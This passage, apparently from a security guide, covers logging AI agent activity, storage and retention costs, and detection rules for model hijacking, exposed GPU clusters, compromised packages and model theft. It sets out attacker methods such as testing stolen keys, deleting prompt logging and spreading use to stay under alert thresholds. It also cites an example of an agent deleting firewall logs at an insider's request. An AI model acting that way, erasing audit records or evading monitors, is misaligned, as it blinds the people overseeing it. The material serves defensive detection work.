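These conventions have changed often. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 added conventions for tool servers, and version 1.40 added spans for document retrieval. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) found no official release there as of 21 August, and in early December Holloran reported that everything there still had the status "Development". Older sensors keep their old field names by default, so a SIEM may receive old names from one application and new names from another in the same company, and a rule written for one set of names will miss records that use the other.

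Input token counts can differ between providers even when the field name is the same. Providers cache recently used text so that they don't have to process it again. If a request has 100,000 input tokens and 98,000 of them come from the cache, OpenAI reports 100,000 and Anthropic reports 2,000, because Anthropic lists cached tokens separately. The OpenTelemetry field should contain the total. If a sensor copies Anthropic's figure unchanged, hijackers who reuse a long prompt could appear to use very few tokens.

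Traces also break at the boundary between an agent and its tools. Many agents reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. Greptime explains that unless the agent passes its trace identifier to the MCP server, each side produces a separate trace and nothing links the agent's decision to the server's action. OpenTelemetry's conventions describe how to pass the identifier, but both the agent and the server have to implement them.

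The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) starts from security logs instead, defining common event types that many security products can share. Version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, includes an optional group of fields called the `ai_operation` profile. According to lmodel's *Class*, a reference page on the profile, it adds a description of the model and a context with details such as the protocol, role and session to three existing event types, which cover API calls, data store activity and processes on a machine. Because a model call is still recorded as an ordinary API call, a rule that already looks for API calls from unfamiliar addresses can work on it unchanged.

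Microsoft Sentinel has its own schema for agent events, at version 0.1.0, and nearly all its fields are optional. They include the user, the agents on both sides of an exchange, the model, the token counts and the tool's name. Microsoft doesn't impose a fixed list of event types because agents can do so many things. One product might therefore log "tool call" where another logs "execute tool", and an analyst searching for one won't find the other unless someone has mapped the two names to each other.

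OWASP's Agent Observability Standard (AOS) builds on OCSF. The examples in OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* record a tool call as an OCSF interface call, but put the tool's arguments and the model in a section labelled "unmapped", for data without a standard field. A SIEM can store and search that section, though ready-made rules are unlikely to cover it. The examples declare OCSF version 1.0.0 and don't use the newer `ai_operation` profile. They also include the agent's stated reason for its action, such as "User requested customer information". This can help an analyst follow what happened, but it isn't evidence of the real cause, because a model under an attacker's influence could produce the same sentence.

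The formats hold different parts of what an investigator needs.

| Fact | OpenTelemetry | Sentinel agent events | OWASP's OCSF examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human user | Not among the model-call fields | `ActorUserId` | Absent, with the agent in the user field |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id` | `SrcAgentId` | `actor.user.uid` |
| Access key | No field | No field | Absent |
| Model | `gen_ai.response.model` | `ModelName` | In the "unmapped" section |
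| Input tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | `InputTokensUsed` | Absent |
| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `ToolName` | In the "unmapped" section |
| Tool arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, opt-in | No field | In the "unmapped" section |
| Trace identifier | On every span | No field | `trace.uid` |

The access key is the most serious omission, because attackers usually hijack models with stolen keys. A team can add a custom field for it or get it by joining these records with the provider's log.

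### One request as a normalised record

Suppose customer 1041 does get the freight company's chatbot to look up customer 2210's order. Once the SIEM has converted the sensors' output, the record might look like this:

```
time:            2026-12-03T10:42:07Z
trace_id:        4e1b9d2207f34c5aa86e3f90b1d7c25e
user:            customer-1041
source_address:  203.0.113.24
agent:           support-chatbot 3.2
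key_id:          KEY-7F3A
model:           example-model-2026-09
input_tokens:    1640
output_tokens:   38
tool:            find_order
arguments:       {"order": "FR-58213"}
result_owner:    customer-2210
status:          success
```

The user's identity must come from the website's sign-in, not from the conversation, where a visitor can type any customer number. The agent field names the program that acted for the user. Without it, the database log would show only an account that several programs might share. The version number helps trace a problem that began with an update.

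The key field holds only the key's identifier, because anyone who can read the SIEM could use the secret itself. With the identifier, the SOC knows which key to revoke and can search the provider's log for other places where the key has appeared. The model field gives the exact version that answered, which may be more specific than the name the application requested. An analyst needs that version to rerun the prompt. An expensive model that the chatbot has never used is also a reason to suspect hijacking.

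The token counts are normal here, so an alert on cost would miss this attack. The tool's name doesn't help much either, because `find_order` runs for every customer who asks about a parcel. The arguments identify one order, and an analyst could look up its owner. The chatbot's developers made that lookup unnecessary by adding `result_owner`, which doesn't match the user. That field contains only a customer number, so the SIEM never receives the other customer's address.

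The trace identifier links this record to those of later steps. After the lookup, the chatbot sends the result to the model in a second call, and the model writes the visitor's answer. In Greptime's example of an order query, the first call uses 1,523 input tokens and the second uses 2,841. The second call has its own record with the same trace identifier. The records of the database query and the filter's verdict also include the identifier if the application passes it along.

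The provider's log uses its own request identifier. On Bedrock, developers could put the trace identifier in a tag that the application attaches to the request. AWS warns against putting secrets in these tags, because on `bedrock-mantle` CloudTrail copies them word for word. Alternatively, the application can save the provider's request identifier with its own record. If it does neither, an analyst has to match the two logs by time, which is guesswork when the chatbot serves several customers in the same second.

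## Storing the records: cost, privacy and protection from tampering

The normalised record of customer 1041's request is about 400 characters long, although the model read 1,640 tokens to answer it. Such a record omits what the customer typed, but storing that text costs more and puts other people's confidential information in the log.

### What the text costs

Suppose a large retailer's assistant handles 2 million requests a day, and each request and its answer together come to 3,000 tokens. A token of English text averages about 4 bytes, so the daily volume is

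2,000,000 × 3,000 × 4 = 24,000,000,000 bytes, or 24 GB.

If the retailer keeps only a 1 KB summary of each request, it stores about 2 GB a day.

Many SIEM vendors charge by the gigabyte. Microsoft Sentinel's pay-as-you-go list price in the East US region was $4.30 per GB on 20 October 2026, according to UnderDefense, a security company that sells services for Sentinel. At that rate, the text costs $103.20 a day, or about $37,700 a year, and the summaries cost $8.60 a day, or about $3,100 a year. A customer that commits to 100 GB a day pays $2.96 per GB, so if the retailer's other logs already filled that commitment, the text would add about $71 a day.

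The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which security agencies from five countries wrote together in 2026, warns that agent logs grow large and are often repetitive. One cause is that an agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If each of ten steps adds 3,000 tokens, the conversation reaches 30,000 tokens, but a log of the full requests contains 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 165,000. Logging software can avoid most of the repetition by storing only the new part of each request, with a reference to the earlier parts.

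Some participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. At small volumes, storage cost is a weak reason to do so. If the freight company's chatbot handles 5,000 requests a day of the same length, their text comes to 60 MB and costs about 26 cents a day, and the company's reason to discard text is privacy rather than cost.

### Cheaper choices and what each one loses

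Sentinel stores data in two tiers. Detection rules run only on the analytics tier, for which Microsoft charges the $4.30 rate. Staff can search the cheaper data lake tier on demand. According to UnderDefense, the lake costs $0.05 per GB to take data in, $0.10 per GB to process it and $0.026 per GB per month to store it. Microsoft bills lake storage as if the data were compressed to a sixth of its size.

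The table compares the retailer's options over 30 days. Every total includes $258 for keeping the summaries in the analytics tier, and the last row assumes that the prompt filter raises an alert on 1% of requests.

| Text the retailer keeps | Cost for 30 days | What an investigator can't do |
|---|---|---|
| None | $258 | Find out what a thief asked the model with a stolen key |
| All of it, in the analytics tier for 90 days | $3,354 | Read prompts more than 90 days old |
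| One request in 20, in the analytics tier | $413 | Reconstruct a particular attack, or find everyone who received an answer based on a poisoned document |
| All of it, in the lake for 30 days | $369 | Read the prompts from an intrusion that the SOC discovers two months later |
| All of it, in the lake for a year | $404 | Rely on a SIEM rule that reads the text and raises an alert within minutes |
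| Only requests that set off the filter | $289 | Examine the attacks that the filter missed |

Sampling here costs slightly more than storing a year of complete text in the lake, and it is likely to miss the most important evidence. If an attacker tries 20 variations of a prompt, the sample has a 64% chance of containing at least one, so the SOC may learn that someone was trying. But if only one variation worked, the sample probably doesn't include it.

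The analytics price includes 90 days of storage, so a company that deletes its prompts after 30 days saves no money, though it leaves less for a thief to steal. Keeping text longer than 90 days costs extra. For the retailer, keeping a full year of text in the analytics tier would add about $660 a month, while moving the older text to the lake would add about $29.

Keeping text for only a short time does the most harm in slow attacks. Suppose the SOC discovers in December that someone stole an API key in August. Summaries kept for a year would show when the thief used it, from where and for how many tokens. Without the text, the company couldn't tell whether the answers contained customers' data, so it might not know whom to warn. A slow attempt to copy a model through its answers is just as hard to investigate without the text.

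An investigator can still answer these questions when the text is in the lake, but at $0.005 per GB scanned, searching a month of the retailer's text costs $3.60 and searching a year costs $43.80. Using the summaries first to narrow the search to a few hours or users keeps the cost low. The bigger drawback is that nobody searches the lake without a reason. The retailer can partly make up for this by running the prompt filter before storage and putting its verdict in the summary, where a rule can check it.

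Keeping text only when the filter raises an alert is cheap, but investigators then have no text for the requests it missed, and the company can't check unflagged requests to measure how often that happens. The record also usually omits the harmless-looking messages that led up to the flagged one. To reduce these problems, the retailer could keep all text in the lake for 30 days and copy a whole conversation to longer storage whenever any alert concerns it, including an alert about a stolen password or a strange tool call. For most companies with a high volume of requests, this is probably the best compromise, along with keeping summaries in the analytics tier for a year or more.

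### The log as a target

Employees paste contracts and unreleased figures into AI assistants, customers type their addresses, and developers include passwords in the code they want fixed. The Australian Signals Directorate considers agentic systems attractive to attackers because they gather prompts, company documents and access keys in one place. A full log of such a system contains copies of all three, often going back months, so an intruder may gain more from the log than from the system.

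Rao and colleagues list the risk of infringing security and privacy among the barriers to monitoring AI. One of their sources calls this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", because a more detailed record reveals more about a person. Some tools avoid the problem by reporting only on groups of conversations. The SOC might learn from such a report that questions about other people's orders had doubled, but not which customer was asking them.

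Summaries can also reveal personal information. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on agent identifiers that an outsider could work out who the user is from timestamps and details of an agent's activity, even if the identifier itself reveals nothing. The freight company's summaries contain a customer number and a network address, so they too are personal data, and the company needs to restrict access to them even if it never stores a prompt.

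Redaction software can remove sensitive text before the records are stored. It finds card numbers, email addresses and access keys by their format, and names with a trained classifier. It works poorly on secrets without a recognisable form, such as a planned merger or a customer's description of an illness. Rao and colleagues found a similar weakness in a study of real chatbot conversations, where detectors of personal information mostly missed sensitive sexual content.

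Redaction also destroys evidence. In the case of the supplier's contract with its hidden instruction to email invoices, masking every email address would remove the attacker's, which an analyst would search for first in the mail logs. If the invoice data in the assistant's answer were masked too, the company could no longer tell whose information had leaked. An analyst also can't replay a redacted prompt faithfully, because the model may react differently to the altered text.

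A company can keep some of this evidence by replacing each sensitive value with a code calculated from the value and a secret key. The same email address always produces the same code, so an analyst can see that one address appeared in forty prompts, or calculate the code for a suspect address and search for it. If the codes were calculated without a key, a thief could run every possible phone number through the same calculation and match the results to the stored codes.

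Sentinel can redact text as it arrives, and Microsoft includes this in the processing charge for tables that exist only in the lake. But by then the text has left the application, and other systems may have copied it. For example, Amazon Bedrock's invocation log stores the full request regardless of what the application's own sensor removes.

Most analysts can work from the summaries. The company can store the full text separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends, and let only a few investigators open it, with a stated reason and a record of each viewing. A practical arrangement is to keep a redacted copy for ordinary searches and to keep the original for a few weeks in a separate store that two people must agree to open. The company should remove passwords and access keys from both copies, since an investigator needs to know only which key leaked and the company has to replace it anyway.

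Encryption protects the text if someone steals a disk or a backup. It doesn't protect the text from an intruder who signs in with an investigator's account, because the system decrypts the text for that account. If the company encrypts each day's text with a different key, it can make a day's text unreadable, even in forgotten backups, by destroying that day's key.

### Keeping the records intact

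An intruder who can edit the logs can erase evidence of the intrusion, and an agent with broad permissions can do it for them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example in which a company grants an agent wide write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch on all machines and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, even though the insider isn't on the team that runs the machines.

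The agencies make two recommendations that would have prevented this: running agents in isolated environments that have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. They also say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

In a common design, a sensor or gateway outside the agent's control sends each record straight to a collector that accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. The stored logs belong in a separate cloud account with different administrators, so that an intruder who takes over the application's account can't reach them. The freight company's coding agent lacks these protections, because it writes its log to a file on the developer's laptop and could edit that file with the same tools it uses for code. Until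 the company installs a gateway, it can forward each log entry to a collector as soon as the entry appears, which leaves the agent little time to change it.

Many cloud providers offer write-once storage, which prevents even an administrator from deleting a file before a set date. A hash chain also makes edits visible, because each record includes a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole previous record. Changing one record breaks the match with the fingerprint in the next. An intruder who controls the entire store could recalculate every fingerprint after the change, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place the intruder can't reach.

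Write-once storage can conflict with the duty to delete personal data. Destroying the encryption key resolves most of that conflict, because the file stays in place but nobody can read it. If staff had to approve every routine deletion of old logs, they would soon approve them without looking. It makes more sense to delete expired records automatically on a fixed schedule and require human approval for anything outside it.

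An attacker can achieve much the same effect as deleting records by switching off content capture, removing a sensor or shortening the retention period, so the SOC should receive an alert on each of these changes from the control-plane logs. According to UnderDefense, Microsoft waits 30 days after a Sentinel customer shortens the total retention period before it removes the data, which gives the SOC some time to react.

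These measures don't guarantee that a record was true when the system wrote it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives another invented example, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's permissions to approve payments. The audit log is intact and looks legitimate because every action ran under the agent's trusted identity. The agencies therefore recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's own reports against the system logs. Here, the payment system's records and the tool's network connections would be more useful than another copy of the agent's log.

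### Legal duties to keep logs

The most specific duties come from the EU AI Act and apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The law firm Cooley describes two groups of these systems. Annex III covers systems for uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, must build them to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system in use. The article doesn't mention prompts, and a company could often comply with good summaries. Logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising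 faces in a crowd, must be more detailed and include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping the logs of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives this minimum for deployers, the organisations that use such a system, and Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. According to datenschutz notizen, a German privacy publication, each side has to keep only the logs under its own control, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. The rule therefore doesn't give customers access to a vendor's prompt logs if the vendor exports only sign-ins.

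None of these duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them without rewording the three articles. The duties will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Cooley attributes the Annex III postponement mainly to delays in the technical standards that companies need to show compliance.

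The amended law also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before their compliance date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The freight company's three AI systems probably fall outside the high-risk categories, but software that ranks applicants for driving jobs would normally fall within them. If the vendor starts selling that software in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the logging duties may never apply to it.

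Neither Defender XDR nor Sentinel keeps records for six months by default, but keeping the retailer's summaries in the lake from day 91 to the end of the sixth month would cost less than a dollar a month.

Other laws limit retention. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, so a company that stores prompts for a year needs a reason for the whole year. The possibility of an attack is a weak reason to keep every customer's full conversation, but a stronger reason to keep the summaries. In the United States, however, a company that expects to be sued generally has to preserve relevant records, so its deletion schedule needs a way to exempt particular conversations.

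## Detecting stolen accounts and attacks on AI infrastructure

SIEM and XDR platforms are best at catching attacks that leave ordinary traces, such as calls made with a stolen key from a new network, or an unfamiliar process on a GPU machine.

### Model hijacking, step by step

Sysdig, a cloud security company, says it coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024. The attack that led to the name, described in *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), began on a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. The attackers stole cloud credentials from the server and used a script that could test credentials against ten AI services, including Amazon Bedrock and OpenAI. They probably meant to sell the access, because some requests came from software that relays many customers' prompts through a pool of keys.

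The script tested Bedrock by asking a Claude model for an answer of at most −1 tokens. That limit is invalid, so Bedrock returned a `ValidationException` error, which showed the thieves that their credentials worked and the model was already enabled. An `AccessDenied` error would have meant that the credentials couldn't access the model. The test produced no text, but CloudTrail logged it with the network address, the model and the client software, a Python library on Windows 10. That software would look odd for a key that belongs to a Linux server.

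The attackers also queried Bedrock to check whether it was storing prompts. According to its documentation, the relay software won't use an AWS key that has prompt logging on.

By September the thieves were less cautious. According to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), they enabled models the victim had never used, and some deleted the prompt logging settings instead of avoiding accounts that had them, though CloudTrail still recorded the calls. Sysdig saw a few hundred requests on most days, then 61,000 in three hours on 11 July.

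Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes a case from CrowdStrike's 2026 threat hunting report. An attacker with a long-term access key checked what the account could do and found that it couldn't use the AI models. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials with more permissions and completed the provider's access requirements in the administration console. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes before the provider's rate limit slowed them. They covered several models and regions, and many seemed to come from the attacker's own customers.

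Brucato put the possible cost at $46,080 a day. This is a worst case, in which a thief uses the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in four regions at an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080.

Sysdig's later figure of over $100,000 a day, for the more expensive Claude 3 Opus, is also an estimate. The newest figures come from real incidents. Google and its incident response firm Mandiant found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes them as saying the total reached $1 million at some organisations. In one case, an attacker's 500,000-plus calls in under eight hours cost the victim nearly $1 million, or about $2 a call.

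Each step of a hijacking leaves a record that a rule can use. The Bedrock event names below come from Sysdig's two reports.

| What the thief does | Record | Detection rule | Usual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the key from a new place | Network address and client software on each call | Alert when a key makes a call from a network it hasn't used in the past 90 days | A new data centre, or a developer working from a hotel |
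| Tests the key's permissions | `ValidationException` or `AccessDenied` on a model call | Alert when an account that has never called a model gets either error, or when any account gets them in three regions within an hour | A typing mistake, or a new application with incomplete permissions |
| Checks whether content capture is on | `GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` | Alert only if the same account has set off another rule that day | Compliance software that reads the setting every night |
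| Turns content capture off | `DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` | Alert every time | An engineer rebuilding the settings |
| Enables a model | `PutFoundationModelEntitlement` | Alert unless the request comes from the account that the company reserves for this | A team trying out a new model |
| Calls models the company doesn't use | Model name on each call | Alert on the first call from a key to a model | An upgrade to a new version |

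These rules need updating. Brucato's published rule matches `ValidationException` errors on the `InvokeModel` call. Thieves began using a newer call, `Converse`, within 30 days of its release, and CloudTrail logs it under its own name, so a rule that lists only `InvokeModel` misses it. Some thieves cause no errors. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that collected keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with valid requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. The rule for new networks can still catch a tiny request because it doesn't depend on volume.

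The alert on newly enabled models is probably the most useful of the six for the effort it takes. In several of Mandiant's incidents, the AI services were off when the thief gained access, and Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised enablement as a critical security event. Models are enabled rarely enough that the SOC can ask about every case. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) points out that a company with a cloud account can be a victim even if it uses no AI models. The rule is easiest to write for such a company because any model call is suspicious.

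Attackers already get around rules that track one account at a time. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting service accounts, which are accounts for programs, to get around rate limits. None of those accounts existed long enough to have a baseline. In a November 2025 intrusion, the attackers used 19 different AWS identities, according to *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026). The SIEM should therefore also add up tokens for the whole cloud account, count new service accounts per hour, and link each new account to the one that created it.

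### How quickly a token alert fires

Suppose a key normally uses 2.0 million tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 0.4 million. The standard deviation measures how far a typical day strays from the average. If the SOC sets the alert at four standard deviations above the average, it fires at

2.0 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.6 million tokens in a day.

At 500 million tokens a day, a thief uses about 347,000 a minute. If the theft starts at midnight, when the count is zero, the count passes the 3.6 million limit in 10.4 minutes. The alert fires sooner in the afternoon, because normal use has already added to the day's count.

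The alert reaches the SOC later than that. If the logs arrive 15 minutes late and the rule runs every 30 minutes, the delay could be as long as 10 + 15 + 30 = 55 minutes. By then the thief would have used about 19 million tokens, worth about $306 at Brucato's average price. The thief who ran up nearly $1 million in eight hours was spending about $125,000 an hour and would have passed the threshold almost at once. The 45 minutes of log and rule delays would still have cost about $94,000, and a lower threshold wouldn't have reduced that loss. To stop a thief who spends that fast, the company needs a rule on requests per minute that runs continuously, or a spending cap that the provider enforces.

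The delay also matters because the thief may be doing more than running prompts. In the November 2025 intrusion, the attackers went from stolen credentials to administrator rights in eight minutes, according to *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026). An administrator can switch off much of the monitoring before a token alert arrives.

Thieves who use a stolen key slowly are harder to detect. A thief who uses 1.5 million tokens a day raises the key's daily average to 3.5 million, just under the limit. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig says that an attacker with modest use might "fly under the radar", while 2 billion tokens a day may show up as a spike.

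People who resell access know this and spread the load across many keys. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* reports that one relay had 55 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider. If a reseller divided 500 million tokens a day evenly among 55 keys like the one above, each key would carry an extra 9.1 million tokens and still set off the alert, but only after nearly eight hours. To stay below the limit on an average day, the reseller would need at least 313 keys. Some relays have hundreds of credentials, so the SOC has to rely on the rules for new networks and new models to catch resellers who spread the load that widely.

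Legitimate use also sets off the token alert, for example when a team reprocesses a year of documents or a bug makes an application repeat the same request all night. The bug is worth an alert anyway, because the company pays for the repeated requests.

### Exposed servers and hijacked GPUs

Some attackers don't need a stolen key because the company has left its machines open. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work over a cluster of machines. If an operator leaves Ray's job submission interface open to the internet without authentication, anyone who finds it can run code on the cluster. De Yeager explains in *ShadowRay 2.0* that Ray's developers have left this flaw unpatched because it follows from a long-standing design decision, so each operator has to keep the interface private.

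Attackers exploited the flaw between September 2023 and March 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) describes a larger, later campaign that exploited it again. In that campaign, the hijacked clusters formed a botnet, a group of machines under one attacker's control, which spread by itself to other clusters.

Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure* describes the steps of the attack. The attackers first submit a harmless-looking test job that makes the cluster contact an address they control. If it does, they know the cluster is open, and they submit scripts that count its processors and GPUs and search for cloud and database passwords. They then use Ray's own scheduling feature to place malware, including the cryptocurrency miner XMRig, on every machine in the cluster. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* lists other techniques that leave traces,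 such as creating scheduled tasks and system services, disguising processes and changing firewall settings.

Comparing GPU load with the list of scheduled jobs may find nothing here, because the attacker's jobs also go through the scheduler. The SOC has to compare the job list with something the attacker doesn't control, such as the list of people and addresses allowed to submit jobs. The freight company could apply this rule as soon as its scheduler log reaches the SIEM. False alarms usually come from new colleagues and staff who connect through a different VPN.

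Two other rules cover the rest of the sequence:

- The SIEM raises an alert when a cluster machine looks up an internet address that no machine in the cluster has contacted before. In this campaign, the test jobs contacted addresses under `oast.fun`, which belong to a free testing tool called interact.sh. Legitimate security testers use the same tool, and software updates also bring new addresses.
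- The XDR raises an alert when a process that Ray started creates a scheduled task or a system service. Installation scripts do this as well, but administrators seldom run them as Ray jobs.

A single model server is easier to expose than a cluster. Cohen and Fogel (2026) report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that the security company Pillar Security put decoy servers on the internet and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* adds that the attackers looked for Ollama on port 11434 and other model services on port 8000, and that attempts began within hours of a server appearing in public scan results. Because no real company owned the decoys, the session count measures only how actively criminals are looking for exposed servers. The speed of the attempts suggests that a weekly check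 for exposed servers is too slow.

A company that runs its own model gets no bill from a provider, so a spending alert won't reveal the theft. A rule on the network logs can instead alert when a machine outside the company completes a connection to a model server and receives data. Failed connections are not a useful signal because scanners constantly try every address on the internet. Port 8000 also causes false alarms because developers often use it for ordinary test websites, so it helps to have the XDR check which program is listening.

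In other cases the intruder creates the exposed server. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* summarises a Mandiant investigation from Google's September 2026 report. The attacker found a GitHub access token that a developer had accidentally exposed and used it to enter the victim's Google Cloud account. The attacker then enabled an AI service, put AI software on a public address, changed the firewall to let in outsiders, created a service account with editing rights, and exported its key. Later the attacker requested a larger Nvidia GPU quota and ran several big machines at the victim's expense.

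The control-plane log can record these changes, but a legitimate team launching an AI product could also enable a service, open the firewall and request GPUs, so a rule that alerts on any single change would produce mostly false alarms. A better rule alerts when one account makes three or more of these changes within a day and the company's change records contain no matching request. Exporting a service account key should count for more than the other changes, because a program running inside the cloud rarely needs an exported key.

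### A compromised package

AI applications depend on many third-party packages, and an attacker who alters a popular one can get into any machine that installs the altered version. LiteLLM is a Python package that gives applications a single interface to many model providers. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public site for Python packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that the package is downloaded more than 95 million times a month. The malware collected credentials, tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed backdoors that let the attacker return later.

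The package was a good place to steal keys because it sits between an application and all its model providers. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only if a program loaded a particular part of the package. Version 1.82.8 included `litellm_init.pth`, a type of file that Python processes whenever it starts. Willison (2026) notes in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the package was enough to run the malware, even if no program used it.

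The LiteLLM attack was found without a SIEM. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, the malware caused havoc on the computer of Callum McMahon, a research scientist, who then raised the alarm. PyPI blocked the package within hours. Quieter malware might have lasted much longer.

Once the compromise is public, the SOC can search its software inventory and build logs for the two version numbers. Build machines often exist for only a few minutes, so an inventory taken once a day will not include all of them. The search also will not detect the next compromised package, which will have a different name.

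A rule based on behaviour stays useful for longer. The XDR can raise an alert when a Python process reads files that hold cloud credentials and then sends data to an address the company has never contacted. The rule includes the unfamiliar address because reading the credentials isn't suspicious by itself. AWS's own command-line tool is a Python program that reads the same files. The usual false alarm is a developer connecting to a new service for the first time.

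A company can also detect a malicious package before it runs by comparing each new version with the project's published source and flagging any version that has no counterpart there. According to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack Part 2* (2026), the attackers used credentials stolen from a maintainer to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and neither version appeared in the project's GitHub repository. Small projects often upload releases without recording them on GitHub, so this rule suits a short list of important packages. It wouldn't help if attackers put their code in the repository first. Waiting a few days before installing new versions would have avoided both LiteLLM uploads, but it also delays security fixes.

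If all these rules fail, the stolen keys may still turn up in the hijacking rules, when someone uses them from a new network.

### Commands hidden in traffic to an AI service

Malware usually needs to receive commands, and a connection to an unfamiliar server can reveal it. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that avoided such a server by fetching its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building AI assistants. It then ran them on the victim's machine. Microsoft's incident response team found the backdoor in July 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor* reports that the intruders had already had access for several months. They had also added malicious libraries to tools from Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming software.

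A rule that blocks known bad addresses can't catch malware that connects to OpenAI, since the address is OpenAI's own and the connection uses ordinary encryption. If the malware uses the attacker's own OpenAI account, the company's provider log won't record the activity either. The best remaining evidence is on the infected machine, where the XDR can record which program opened the connection.

The rule raises an alert when a program that isn't on the approved list connects to a model provider. How well it works depends on where the malware runs. At the freight company, eleven developers' laptops contact a model provider all day, so one more program doing so would attract little attention. The same connection from the payroll server would stand out, since nothing on that server should call a model. The SOC should give the rule a high priority on servers and a lower one on developers' machines,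 where new tools and scripts cause most of the false alarms.

An attacker can get around the approved list by tampering with a program on it, so that the program loads a malicious library and opens the connection itself. To detect this, the XDR has to log which libraries each program loads and flag any that lack a valid signature. A company that forces all model traffic through a gateway has a simpler defence, because any attempt to reach the provider directly appears as a failed connection in the firewall log.

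Google found that an intruder had installed a backdoor that used a language model to turn its instructions into commands, which it then ran on the machine. Such malware can run different commands each time, so a rule that looks for a fixed command may miss it, but the connection to the model still appears in the network records.

### Stolen or altered model files

Google's September 2026 report also covers thefts of proprietary models, prompts and source code from organisations in healthcare, government, media and technology, according to SecurityBrief. The rules for hijacked keys come from logs of real attacks, while the rules for model files are based more on how such files are normally used, so a team should expect to adjust the model-file rules.

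A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 GB. A thief who gets into the storage account has to read the files to copy the model, so the first rule to write is an alert when any account other than the serving machines' reads a large part of them. Most false alarms come from backup software and engineers testing a new server. The company can exempt the backup account, but the rule will then miss a thief who takes over that account.

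A thief on a machine that serves the model doesn't set off that rule, because the machine reads the weights in normal operation. Outbound volume is the better signal there. If the machine sends 50,000 answers a day of about 2 KB each, its normal traffic is 100 MB a day, and copying the model means sending 1,400 times as much. On a 1 gigabit per second connection, the copy takes about 19 minutes. The SOC can set the limit far above normal use and still catch a thief who copies the model quickly.

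A thief who sends 100 MB a day only doubles the normal traffic, but would need almost four years to steal the weights. Compressing the weights to half a byte each cuts that to about one year, with some loss of quality.

Monitoring outbound traffic volume is unlikely to catch the theft of a small model. The freight company's forecasting model might be 40 MB, about the size of a few photographs, so a copy would not stand out from ordinary traffic. Outbound volume is also a poor signal for a copy from one cloud account to another, since the data may never cross the company's own network. Only the storage service's records of file reads would show that copy, if the company has turned them on. Teams should also watch the control-plane log for changes that make storage readable from another account.

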